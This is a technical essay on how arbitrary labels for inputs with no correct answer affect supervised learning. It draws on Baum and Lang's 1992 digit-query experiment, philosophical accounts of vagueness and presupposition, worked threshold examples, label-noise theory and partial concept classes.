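# What happens when training assigns arbitrary labels to inputs that have no correct answer

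## Inputs with no correct answer and the labels they are given

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from labeled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as an email, with a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", and the program looks for a function that maps inputs to labels. The standard theory assumes that every input has a correct label. Many datasets contain inputs that have none, because the question does not apply to them, because nothing determines the answer, or because nobody could ever find out. These are no-answer inputs, and the others are defined inputs. Someone usually labels the no-answer inputs anyway, and the program learns from those labels along with the rest.

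### The digit experiment of 1992

Eric Baum and Kevin Lang ran into the problem in 1992, when they tried to teach a program to tell handwritten digits apart. They were working on active learning, in which the program chooses the inputs for people to label. Most active learners choose from a stock of real inputs, but Baum and Lang's program could build new ones.

Bary (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, describes the design. The program had to separate two digits, say 5 and 7, with a halfspace: a rule that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "7" if the total passes a threshold. Geometrically, this is a flat boundary through the space of all images. The program started from one real image of each digit. Every point on the straight line between them is a blend of the two,

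$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_5 + t\,x_7, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and a boundary that separates the two digits has to cross that line somewhere. An algorithm that Baum had published in 1991 finds the crossing by binary search. It asks for the label of the middle blend, discards half the line and repeats, so that $k$ correct answers pin the crossing down to within $2^{-k}$ of the line's length.

Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if they had to type an answer for each blend as the blends flashed up one at a time. So they let people scan through the blends with a mouse and click on the image that seemed to lie at the edge of recognizability. A click is equivalent to labeling every blend on one side of that image "5" and every blend on the other side "7".

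The program did worse on digits from the dataset than three ordinary learning methods that received extra real digits instead of clicks. It also did worse than a baseline that placed the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. It beat only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint. The halfway baseline used no human answers beyond the identity of the two starting images, so the program would have done better without the clicks.

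Baum and Lang concluded that the question lay outside human competence. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe the typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7", on which people gave very inconsistent answers. In the retelling by Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, many of the images contained no recognizable symbol. Bary thinks that the field read too much into the failure, because looking for the edge of a digit is an odd task, other questions might have suited people better, and the program had no extra real digits to learn from. The lack of extra digits could explain why the program lost to the three ordinary methods, but not why it lost to the halfway baseline, which had none either.

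Constructed queries can work very well when the answers don't come from a person who may find them confusing. In a 1990 test by Baum and Lang, a computed function with a value for every input supplied the answers, and query learning succeeded on problems where 150 hours of ordinary training had stalled. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed its own experiments on yeast. Each label was whether a given mutant grew in a given medium, which the laboratory could always observe, and the method cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, point out that for halfspaces in two dimensions, constructed queries make the error fall exponentially with the number of labels, while queries from a stock of real inputs allow only a polynomial fall.

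The same problem recurred with image-generating networks. According to *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023), Zhu and Bento (2017) generated images for experts to label, but nobody could classify many of them. Chen and colleagues (2021) also generated their images, of calcified heart valves, but took the labels from a physics simulation, and labelling became up to ten times as efficient as with randomly generated images. These projects differ in many ways besides the source of the labels, so comparing them is not a controlled test, but they all suggest that generated inputs are more useful when the labels don't depend on human judgement.

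### What the standard theory assumes

A little vocabulary shows where a blur causes trouble. The training distribution, written $\mathcal{D}$, is the source from which inputs come, with some inputs likelier than others. The target $h^*$ is the function that gives each input its correct label. The hypothesis class is the set of functions that the program may choose from; for Baum and Lang it was the set of halfspaces. The loss measures how bad a chosen function $\hat h$ is. Bary uses the simplest one, the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh input:

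$$L(\hat h) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) \neq h^*(x)\big].$$

A program cannot compute this because it has only a finite training set. The usual substitute is empirical risk minimization, which chooses the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

The formula needs $h^*(x)$ to exist for every $x$ that $\mathcal{D}$ can produce. If $x$ is a no-answer input, "$\hat h(x)$ is wrong" has no meaning. Angluin and colleagues allow for this in their definitions: a concept comes with its own domain, and inputs outside the domain are neither positive nor negative examples of it. A dataset with a filled-in label in every row has lost that distinction. Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs are no-answer inputs. The error that training tries to reduce is then

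$$(1-q)\cdot(\text{error on defined inputs}) \;+\; q\cdot(\text{disagreement with the filled-in labels}).$$

Only the first term measures correctness. If no function in the class can make both terms small, the program will trade a higher value of one for a lower value of the other. Any resulting change in its outputs on defined inputs is spillover.

### Five kinds of trouble with a label

People use "noisy labels" for several situations that have little in common.

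- A question is undefined for an input when it presupposes something false. "Is the present King of France bald?" asks about nobody.
- It is indeterminate when it applies but a vague word leaves it open. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the example of whether a man of 180 cm is tall.
- It is unknowable when the answer depends on something that never happened. Nobody can find out whether a cardiac-arrest patient who died after doctors withdrew life support would otherwise have recovered.
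- It is contested when people agree on the facts and differ in their values. Two annotators can understand a joke about religion in exactly the same way and disagree about whether a chatbot should tell it.
- An input is mislabelled when a correct answer exists and the dataset records a different one, as when someone types "1" under a perfectly clear 7.

Only the mislabelled 7 is label noise in the strict sense, because a correct label exists and the recorded label differs from it. An annotator can correct the 7 by looking at it again, and if most annotators are careful, a majority vote will recover the correct label. Ten more opinions on the 180 cm man would only show how those ten annotators judge him, since he has no correct label to recover.

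The sorting depends on the question as much as on the input. For the blur between a 5 and a 7, "Which digit did the writer mean?" is undefined because no one wrote it, while "Which digit does it look more like?" is probably indeterminate. Rewording can also turn a contested question into a defined one, for example by asking whether a particular annotator objects to the joke, which is a matter of fact. In the unknowable cases, there may be a fact about what would have happened to the patient, and if so, a filled-in label may well be false. But nobody could ever correct it, so when building a dataset, these cases belong with the no-answer inputs.

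### Whether undefined and vague questions have answers after all

Philosophers dispute the first two entries on that list. Bertrand Russell held that "The King of France is bald" is false if there is no such king. P. F. Strawson held that the sentence presupposes a king, and that without one it is indeterminate or has no truth value (PhilPapers, *presuppositional account of descriptions*). Russell thought they disagreed only about how to define "false", according to *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* (Tensmeyer, 2012).

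The dispute between Russell and Strawson may be verbal, but it changes the training data. A labeller who follows Strawson leaves "The King of France is bald" unlabelled. One who follows Russell labels it "false", and must also write "false" beside "The King of France has a full head of hair". The label then depends on both whether the person exists and how much hair they have, and the program has to learn both. A labeller also can't identify the undefined cases by their grammar, because "The King of France is sitting in that chair" has the same form, and Strawson's analysis is much less plausible for it.

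Epistemicists hold that "tall" has a sharp boundary whose location we cannot know. Timothy Williamson states the view in the *Précis of "Vagueness"*: the proposition that a vague sentence expresses in a borderline case is true or false, and we don't know which. He argues that knowledge needs a margin for error, so anyone who judged correctly right at the boundary would be right by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes this argument in its entry on vagueness. If Williamson is right, a borderline case, such as a man of 180 cm, has a correct label, but an annotator cannot know it and can honestly answer only "don't know". Any other answer is right or wrong, so borderline labels do contain label noise, which no audit can detect.

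Supervaluationists hold that borderline cases have no hidden answer for us to be ignorant of. Fine (1975) argues in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that a borderline sentence is neither true nor false, and that a vague sentence is true only if it is true under every admissible way of making the language precise. His example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, yet "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no admissible way of making the two words precise lets both apply. For a labeller, this means that neither "pink" nor "red" is the correct label, but the labels must still be consistent with each other. By the same reasoning, a labeller who marks a man of 180 cm as tall may not mark a man of 181 cm as not tall. A cutoff written into the annotation guidelines satisfies that constraint, while flipping a coin for each man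 will eventually violate it.

Fine also gives a reason to distinguish vague questions from empty ones. Both leave truth-value gaps, but a linguistic decision, which extends a word's meaning without changing it, can close only the gaps that come from vagueness. On this view, "count 180 cm and above as tall" is a legitimate way to complete the definition of "tall", but "write 0 if there is no king" doesn't complete any definition. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* raises an objection that applies even to the height cutoff. It considers whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him, and argues that stipulating an answer changes the topic to one that merely sounds the same. If so, a dataset with a stipulated cutoff would teach a concept similar to tallness rather than tallness itself.

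Learning theory has a rough counterpart to each view. Angluin and colleagues study a teacher who may answer "I don't know" about inputs that do have a correct label, which is close to Williamson's picture. They also describe a model by Frazier and colleagues (1994) in which a set of ordinary concepts represents the teacher's knowledge. The teacher labels an input positive if every concept in the set classifies it as positive, labels it negative if every concept classifies it as negative, and answers "I don't know" if the concepts disagree. This is nearly Fine's rule, and in this model the learner has to reproduce the "I don't know" answers exactly.

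"I don't know" may be the wrong label for an input with no correct answer. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Cian Dorr imagines someone who can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full and has to say whether it is "pretty full". This person may have good reason to stay silent without being ignorant of any fact. A "no answer" label doesn't eliminate vagueness either, because on the usual view "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. On Fine's newer account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a case is borderline only relative to a range of cases, which would make it hard to apply the label to one input at a time.

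Someone building a dataset can treat a borderline case as a no-answer input without settling any of this, because on either view an annotator could label it correctly only by luck.

### Three ways to fill the gap and three things to measure

One way to label an input that has no correct answer is to apply a fixed rule, such as "if undefined, write 0", which produces a convention label. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors (2026)* aims to extract a simple rule-based machine from a neural network that accepts or rejects strings. Its original procedure used such a rule, answering "false" to every query outside an assumed grammar without consulting the network. A revised procedure keeps the rule for one class of these queries, to suppress duplicates, but drops it for another, where it was hiding the network's own answers. A fixed rule can hide answers this way whenever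 its author wrongly assumes that an input has none.

Another way to assign a label is to flip a coin. A third is to let the annotator guess, as Baum and Lang's annotators in effect did with their clicks. Guesses usually follow a pattern, even if they look like coin flips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of judges, who have to rule on borderline cases and cannot plead ignorance. Irrelevant factors such as the weather or the order of the cases then sway their rulings, and the entry notes that a lottery would remove this bias.

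The way these labels are chosen matters because a program trained on many inputs of the same kind, none with a correct answer, can learn how often each label occurs if it is flexible enough. If annotators always write 0, it will learn that label 1 never occurs, and if they flip a fair coin, it will learn that label 1 occurs half the time. If they guess, it will learn whatever rate their habits produced, and may treat that rate as a property of the inputs.

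Arbitrary labels may affect the finished model's accuracy on inputs that have correct answers, which is all that Baum and Lang measured. The labels may also affect what the model outputs on inputs that have none. Angluin and colleagues set this second effect aside in one version of their theory, reasoning that since a person could not be sure how to classify a blurry image, it does not matter how the final rule classifies it. That is sensible for a machine that will only read real digits, but much less so for one whose users will give it blurry images and act on its answers.

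Arbitrary labels may also affect how a model treats kinds of input that were not in its training data. Suppose a digit reader's training set labeled every blur "5", and someone then shows it the letter S. The model may have learned to call anything unclear a 5, or only those particular blurs, and its score on real digits won't show which.

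## How a fixed label moves the learned rule

How much spillover a convention causes depends on how the two parts of the training error trade off. Write $e(h)$ for the error of a rule $h$ on defined inputs and $d(h)$ for its disagreement with the filled-in labels on no-answer inputs, which again make up a share $q$ of the data. The expected training error is then

$$T(h) = (1-q)\,e(h) + q\,d(h).$$

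Suppose $h$ is the rule in the class that does best on defined inputs, and $g$ does worse on them. With enough data, empirical risk minimization will still prefer $g$ to $h$ if

$$q\,[d(h)-d(g)] \;>\; (1-q)\,[e(g)-e(h)].$$

The left side is what $g$ gains on no-answer inputs, and the right side is what it loses on defined ones. The gain is at most $q$, so with unlimited data, the chosen rule's error on defined inputs exceeds the best available error by at most $q/(1-q)$. This bound is about one percentage point if one input in a hundred has no answer, and about 43 points if three in ten have none. Once half have none, the bound is at least 100 points, so it no longer excludes any rule.

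### The threshold example

In a simple example, inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 to 0.7, and inputs above 0.7 have no correct answer. The program learns only a threshold $t$ and predicts 1 for every input above $t$. This is a one-dimensional version of Baum and Lang's halfspace. With $t = 0.5$, the program is right on every input that has a correct answer.

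Now suppose the people who build the dataset write 0 beside every no-answer input. The expected training error becomes

$$T(t)=\begin{cases}0.8-t & \text{for } 0\le t\le 0.5,\\ t-0.2 & \text{for } 0.5\le t\le 0.7,\\ 1.2-t & \text{for } 0.7\le t\le 1.\end{cases}$$

As $t$ increases from 0, the error falls to 0.3 at the correct threshold, $t=0.5$, where the program disagrees with the labels only on the no-answer inputs. The error then climbs to 0.5 at $t=0.7$ and falls again, reaching 0.2 at $t=1$, where the program answers 0 to everything. Always answering 0 is wrong between 0.5 and 0.7, but that stretch is only 0.2 wide, while the region with convention labels is 0.3 wide. So the program learns to always answer 0 and errs on 0.2/0.7 of the defined inputs, or about 29%.

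If the builders label the no-answer inputs 1 instead, the threshold 0.5 matches every label in the dataset and the program makes no errors on defined inputs. It also makes none if the builders drop the no-answer inputs. The defined inputs and their labels are the same in all three cases.

The damage sets in abruptly. Labeling the no-answer inputs 0 would do no harm if their region were slightly narrower than 0.2, but if it were slightly wider, the program would answer 0 on every input whose correct answer is 1. If the defined inputs are held fixed, this change happens when no-answer inputs make up 22% of the data. A test on a dataset with 20% no-answer inputs would therefore show perfect accuracy, while at 25% the program would never answer 1.

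Collecting more data of the same kind makes the program less likely to find the right threshold. With 100 inputs, it succeeds about one time in thirteen, when the sample happens to contain fewer no-answer inputs than inputs between 0.5 and 0.7. With 1,000 inputs, the chance is about three in a million.

### Classes that can fit both regions

The program went wrong because no threshold could produce a 1 between 0.5 and 0.7 and a 0 above 0.7. If it can choose two cutoffs and predict 1 only between them, the cutoffs 0.5 and 0.7 reproduce every label in the dataset. More generally, if the class contains a rule that matches both the correct answers and the convention, the lowest possible $T$ is zero, and any rule with $T(h)=0$ also has $e(h)=0$. If the class also has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way), enough data will bring the program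 as close to zero error as we like. With $n$ examples, some spillover remains near 0.7 because the program has to estimate the upper cutoff from them and will typically miss by an amount on the order of $1/n$.

Statisticians know this condition from work on covariate shift, where the training and test inputs come from different distributions but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If we treat the convention as part of that relation, our problem is a covariate shift, because the training data include no-answer inputs and the test covers only defined ones. Dropping the no-answer inputs is then an extreme case of importance weighting, which reweights training examples to resemble the test inputs. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Shimodaira showed in 2000 that the weighting matters when the model class lacks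 the true function, as when fitting straight lines to a quadratic. If the class does contain the true function, ordinary maximum likelihood finds the best model without weighting. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that for a large set of such problems, no method beats plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor.

These results are reassuring only if the function class contains the combined function, and assigning a fixed label to inputs with no correct answer makes that less likely. As in the example of the bald King of France, the program has to learn when the question applies as well as how to answer it, so a class that contains a function for the original question may not contain the combined one.

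Image classifiers seem to be rich enough, at least for some datasets, to fit arbitrary labels without much effect on other inputs. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by adding photographs from other classes and giving them arbitrary labels from the ten. None of the ten labels is correct for these pictures. A network trained with 30% of them reached 95.11% accuracy, against 93.77% for one retrained without them, and at 60% the retrained network fell further behind, to 90.98%. The retrained networks had fewer pictures to learn from, so I would not read this as a reason to add such labels, but the result is hard to reconcile with much spillover onto ordinary pictures. A large network can also memorize arbitrary labels one by one, which raises separate questions covered in a later section.

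### Labels chosen by coin flip

Suppose the labelers toss a fair coin for each no-answer input instead of following a convention. If a coin decided every label in the dataset, no useful predictor could exist, as Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, points out. Here it decides only the labels above 0.7. Whatever a rule predicts there, it will disagree with half of the labels on average, so $d(h)=1/2$ for every $h$ and

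$$T(h) = (1-q)\,e(h) + \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

Every rule's expected error rises by the same amount, so the best rule stays the best. In the threshold example, the threshold 0.5 now has an expected error of 0.15, and "always 0" has 0.35. The same argument works with $K$ labels if the labelers choose uniformly among them, because every rule then disagrees with a share $(K-1)/K$ of their choices.

In a finite sample the coin flips won't balance exactly, so they add variance. With 100 examples, an unlucky run of zeros above 0.7 will lead the program to the wrong rule in fewer than one sample in a hundred. More data makes this error rarer, whereas it made the damage from the convention label 0 more certain.

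Annotators who guess will usually fall somewhere between a coin and a convention. If they write 1 with probability $p$, independently for each no-answer input, then

$$d(h) = p + (1-2p)\cdot(\text{share of no-answer inputs on which } h \text{ predicts } 1).$$

In the threshold example, the learned rule is "always 0" whenever $p$ is below 1/6. Annotators who write 0 for 85% of the no-answer inputs would therefore harm performance on the inputs that do have answers as much as a strict rule of always writing 0 for the no-answer inputs.

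All of this assumes that the program minimizes the number of errors. That is hard to do computationally, so most programs minimize a smoother loss instead. Logistic regression computes a score $s$ for each input, turns it into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the label is 1, and pays $\log(1+e^{-s})$ if the label is 1 and $\log(1+e^{s})$ if it is 0. With a fair coin for a label, the expected loss is

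$$\tfrac12\big[\log(1+e^{-s})+\log(1+e^{s})\big],$$

which is lowest at $s=0$ and grows roughly like $|s|/2$ on either side. So coin flips no longer add a constant. They pull scores toward zero. A flexible model can give the no-answer inputs a score of zero and leave its other scores alone, and the resulting probability of one half is useful for Chow's rule, under which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. A restricted model may have to change its other scores as well.

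This effect is large in the threshold example when the score is a straight line, $s(x)=w(x-t)$, so that the program again predicts 1 above $t$. At the minimum of the expected loss, the average predicted probability must equal the average label, 0.35, and the average of $x$ times the prediction must equal the average of $x$ times the label, 0.2475. These two conditions give $w\approx4.9$ and $t\approx0.68$. The program therefore predicts 0 up to about 0.68 and errs on about 26% of defined inputs, nearly as many as under the convention label 0. It makes these errors because a straight line with a high score at 0.6 has an even higher score at 0.9, where half of the labels are 0.

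| Labels above 0.7 | Error on defined inputs, minimizing the number of errors | Error on defined inputs, minimizing logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 29% | 29% |
| Always 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Fair coin | 0% | about 26% |
| None (inputs dropped) | 0% | 0% |

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, found a similar shift when they randomly flipped the labels of ordinary inputs. In one of their examples, the inputs 5 and 10 are negative and 11 is positive, and the program can move only its threshold. With the correct labels, logistic loss puts the threshold at 10.51. If each label flips with probability 0.3, the best threshold under logistic loss moves to 9.86, so the program wrongly labels 10 as positive. They also flipped 30% of the labels in a dataset of iris measurements. Logistic regression's accuracy fell from 98.67% to about 90%, while an algorithm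 that minimizes the number of errors stayed at about 97%.

Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that random label flips can reduce a linear classifier to guessing if it minimizes any loss from a broad family of convex ones, as van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson recount in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015). One way to avoid this is to use a loss whose penalties under labels 1 and 0 add up to the same constant at every score. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that a symmetry condition of this kind gives tolerance to uniform random flips. Counting errors satisfies the condition, and so does the loss that van Rooyen and colleagues propose, which is $1-s$ for a positive label and $1+s$ for a negative one, where $s$ is the score. Coin-flip labels then add only a constant to the expected loss, but the size of the scores must be limited because this loss has no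 lower bound.

### Why guarantees for noisy labels do not cover conventions

It is tempting to call convention labels a kind of label noise and rely on the theorems that say learning survives it. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved the basic one. In their model, a process first produces a correctly labeled example and then flips the label with some probability $\eta$ below one half, independently each time. A rule with true error $e$ disagrees with a recorded label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is intact, which has probability $(1-\eta)e$, or the rule is right and the label has flipped, which has probability $\eta(1-e)$. Adding these gives

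$$\text{observed error} = \eta + (1-2\eta)\times\text{true error}.$$

Since $1-2\eta$ is positive, the rule with the lowest true error also has the lowest observed error. With $\eta=0.2$, a perfect rule has an observed error of 0.2, and a rule with a true error of 0.1 has an observed error of 0.26. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) notes that the identity holds even if no rule in the class is perfect. Noisier labels require more data, because the number of examples that guarantees success grows like $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. This factor is 25 at $\eta=0.4$ and infinite at $\eta=0.5$, where the flips destroy all the information in the labels.

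To apply the identity to the threshold example, we have to invent correct labels for the inputs above 0.7, since they have none. Suppose we say they were all 1. The convention then flipped 30% of all labels, which is below one half, and the identity predicts an observed error of 0.3 for the threshold 0.5 and of $0.3+0.4\times0.5=0.5$ for "always 0". But the observed error of "always 0" is 0.2. The prediction fails because the flips depend on the input. The convention flipped every label above 0.7 and none below it. If we say instead that the correct labels above 0.7 were all 0, there is no noise and the identity is trivially true, but "always 0" is then the best threshold for that target. Neither choice gives a guarantee about the defined inputs.

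Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allow the flip rate to depend on the correct label. Let $\rho_1$ be the probability that a correct 1 ends up recorded as 0, and $\rho_0$ the probability that a correct 0 ends up recorded as 1. If both rates are known and add up to less than 1, the program can replace its loss $\ell(s,y)$ for a score $s$ and recorded label $y$ with

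$$\tilde\ell(s,y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{1-y})\,\ell(s,y)-\rho_y\,\ell(s,1-y)}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the correct label. So a program that minimizes it on noisy data is, in expectation, minimizing the loss it would have had on clean data.

This correction works in the threshold example if we again declare that the correct answer above 0.7 was 1. The rates are then $\rho_1=0.3/0.5=0.6$ and $\rho_0=0$, the corrected loss of the threshold 0.5 is 0, that of "always 0" is 0.5, and the program picks the right rule. But this works only because we chose those rates. If we had declared the correct answer above 0.7 to be 0, both rates would be zero and the correction would change nothing. We can't tell from the data which declaration is right. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows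 that even for ordinary label noise, it is impossible to determine the noise rates from noisy labels without further assumptions.

Even after we have chosen, the correction is unreliable. If we change the example so that the correct answer is also 1 below 0.2, the best threshold is still 0.5, but it is now wrong on 29% of the defined inputs. With $\rho_1=3/7$ and $\rho_0=0$, the corrected loss is 0.5 for this threshold and 0.3 for "always 1", so the program picks "always 1" and is wrong on 43% of the defined inputs. It would have picked the best threshold if we had dropped the no-answer inputs. The correction fails because it gives extra weight to every recorded 1, even those far from the convention labels, as if every correct 1 had been equally likely to flip.

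It is still common to assume that, once we know the correct label, the input gives no further information about the recorded one. The 2026 paper on Neyman-Pearson classification calls this the "standard instance independence assumption". A convention violates it by design, because the person applying the convention looks at the input to decide whether the question has an answer.

Researchers have met a related problem in image datasets. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) discusses pictures labeled "jasmine" or "cat" that show neither, such as a zoo map. Correcting the label or the loss may fail for these pictures because their true class may not exist in the dataset. *Instance Correction for Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2021) makes the same objection to loss correction, which models label errors as flips between labels in the given set. Unlike a zoo map, which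 has a correct label outside that set, a no-answer input may have no correct label at all.

### Noise that depends on the input

Newer theory drops the assumption that the flip rate is the same for every input, and this brings it closer to the case of conventions. Manwani and Sastry let the rate be a function $\eta(x)$ of the input. The observed error of a rule $h$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta(x)] + \mathbb{E}\big[(1-2\eta(x))\cdot \mathbf{1}\{h \text{ is wrong at } x\}\big],$$

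where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when $h$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. Each mistake now has its own weight, $1-2\eta(x)$. A clean label gives it a weight of 1 and a fair coin a weight of 0. A convention that always contradicts the supposed correct answer gives it a weight of $-1$, so mistakes in that region lower the observed error. If we suppose once more that the correct answer above 0.7 is 1, the formula gives $0.3$ for the threshold 0.5 and $0.3+0.2-0.3=0.2$ for "always 0", which are the right numbers.

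Manwani and Sastry prove that minimizing the number of errors still finds the best rule under uneven noise if $\eta(x)$ is below one half at every input and some rule in the class is perfect on clean data. Both conditions matter. The second fails in one of their examples, where the true boundary among 16 points is a curve but the program may only draw straight lines. The best line gets two points wrong, but with flip rates of at most 0.4 on the points that affect the comparison, a line that gets four wrong has a lower observed error. So when the class is restricted, uneven noise can lead training to a worse rule even if every label is right more often than wrong.

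Theorists have proposed many variants of this model, and Diochnos's survey lists each one's condition on the flip rates. Massart noise keeps the rate at every input below a fixed bound that is less than one half. Tsybakov noise lets the rate approach one half, but only on a set of inputs whose probability shrinks to zero. Other work allows separate rates $\rho_1(x)$ and $\rho_0(x)$ for the two correct labels and requires their sum to be less than 1 at every input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains that this keeps the recorded label informative about the correct one.

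Labels on inputs with no correct answer narrowly fail that last condition, however the labelers choose them. If the convention is to label every such input 0, a supposed 1 always becomes 0 and a supposed 0 never becomes 1, so the rates are 1 and 0. If a fair coin decides the label, both rates are one half. If annotators write 1 with probability $p$, the rates are $1-p$ and $p$. The two rates always sum to exactly 1 because the recorded label does not depend on any correct answer.

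Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, adopt the same condition. If $\rho$ is an upper bound on the sum of the two rates, a program that minimizes errors on noisy labels does worse than one given clean labels by at most $3\rho$ plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. They also prove that, in the worst case, every method has an error at least proportional to the average noise rate unless it has some clean examples or can make strong assumptions about the data. For a convention, $\rho$ would be 1, so the upper bound would be 3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

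*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to covering conventions, because it allows the noise to change which label is most likely at an input. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of the inputs where the noisy labels carry too little signal about the clean ones, including all those where the most likely label changes. The paper shows that an excess error of about $\varepsilon$ is unavoidable in the worst case, and that a program that ignores the noise comes close to this limit. The theorem doesn't apply to the threshold example, because it assumes that the class contains the best rule for the noisy labels, and here that rule needs two cutoffs. If we suppose that the correct answer above 0.7 is 1, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, but "always 0" has an error of 0.5. A more general inequality in the same paper holds for any rule. It adds to $\varepsilon$ the amount by which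 the rule's observed error exceeds the lowest possible one. That amount is 0.2 here, so the bound is $0.3+0.2=0.5$, which is exactly the error of "always 0".

If the class does contain the two-cutoff rule, all of the 0.3 error lies above 0.7, where it doesn't count as an error. This agrees with the earlier argument about flexible classes.

Ordinary annotation errors usually have a much milder effect than a convention label, which is the most likely label for every input it applies to. Zhu and colleagues examined a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong, and estimated that the most likely label had changed for at most 4% of the pictures. The errors were scattered enough that the correct label was still the most likely one for almost every picture.

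*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares scattered label errors with systematic ones at equal rates, though on questions that do have answers. The task was to sort questions into twelve topics. In one version, the wrong labels were scattered at random over all the other topics. In another, each topic's errors all went to the topic that models most easily confused with it, so that login questions were labelled as password questions. With 20% of labels wrong, a fine-tuned language encoder lost 3.4 points of accuracy to scattered errors and 7.4 to systematic ones, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies lost 6.9 and 10.1. At 40%, the simple classifier lost 19.5 and 35.1. The encoder's figures come from single runs, but the pattern fits the calculations above, in that systematic errors do more damage and the simpler model loses more accuracy to them.

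## Partial concept classes: when no way of filling the gaps keeps a task learnable

Some tasks have no harmless choice of labels for the no-answer inputs. The threshold example did have one, since labeling those inputs 1 did no harm, although labeling them 0 ruined the learned rule. Learning theorists have studied an idealized case in which we can look at every function that might be the target and decide, separately for each one, how to fill in its undefined values. Even with that freedom, some easy tasks become hard however we fill in the values, and some of these are among the easiest learning tasks there are.

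### Partial concepts and their completions

*A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) defines a partial concept as a function $h$ that assigns each input 0, 1 or ⋆, where ⋆ means that $h$ is undefined there. The inputs where $h$ is defined form its support. A partial concept class $H$ is a set of such functions, any of which might be the target. Different functions in the class can be undefined on different inputs.

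In the basic model, the learner sees only examples on which the target is defined, each with its correct label. The class is learnable if, for every error level $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, some finite number of examples is enough to reach error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, however the inputs are distributed. The model's theorems are about what we lose if we replace partial functions with ordinary ones, which are all the standard theory can handle. They are not about bad labels in a dataset, because inputs with no correct answer are never labeled in this model.

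The VC dimension is again the size of the largest set of inputs that $H$ can label in every possible way, or "shatter". The only change is that a ⋆ matches neither label, so a function can help shatter a set only if it is defined on every input in the set.

A completion of $H$ is a class of ordinary functions that can fit every finite dataset that some function in $H$ fits. On a finite domain, replacing every ⋆ in every function with 0 or 1 gives a completion. Any method that learns the completion also learns $H$, so a completion with a finite VC dimension would reduce learning a partial class to learning an ordinary one. In 2019, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour asked whether there is always a completion whose VC dimension is not much larger than that of $H$, a question that arose from their work on learners that must withstand adversarial changes to their inputs.

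### Four ways to fill the same gaps

The class $H$ of all functions from $n$ inputs to $\{0, ⋆\}$ has $2^n$ members. None of them outputs 1, so $H$ cannot shatter even one input, and its VC dimension is 0. Learning $H$ is trivial because predicting 0 is correct wherever an answer exists.

If we replace every ⋆ by 0, all $2^n$ functions become the same constant function and the VC dimension stays at 0. If we replace every ⋆ by 1, we get all binary functions on $n$ inputs, and the VC dimension rises to $n$. If we know only that the target belongs to this larger class, we can infer nothing about its values on inputs we haven't seen. Always answering 0 would still solve the original task, but empirical risk minimization over the completed class might well return a function that is 0 on the training inputs and 1 everywhere else.

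We could also include undefined inputs in the data and ask the learner to predict a third label, "undefined", for them. For this class, that is the same as filling the gaps with 1 and renaming the label. The learner again needs on the order of $n$ examples, because it has to find out where the target is undefined, which could be anywhere. More generally, Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class is learnable with a shared third label exactly when it is learnable without it and the supports of its functions, treated as a class of their own, also have a finite VC dimension.

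The last option is to give each function its own new label. Pabbaraju (2023), in *Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression*, numbers the functions and writes $i+1$ wherever the $i$-th function is undefined. A single example with such a label tells the learner which function is the target. If the learner sees no such label in $m$ examples, it can answer 0 everywhere. This fails only if the undefined inputs have a total probability above $\varepsilon$ and all $m$ examples missed them, which happens with probability at most

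$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

So $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$ this is 60 examples, whatever $n$ is.

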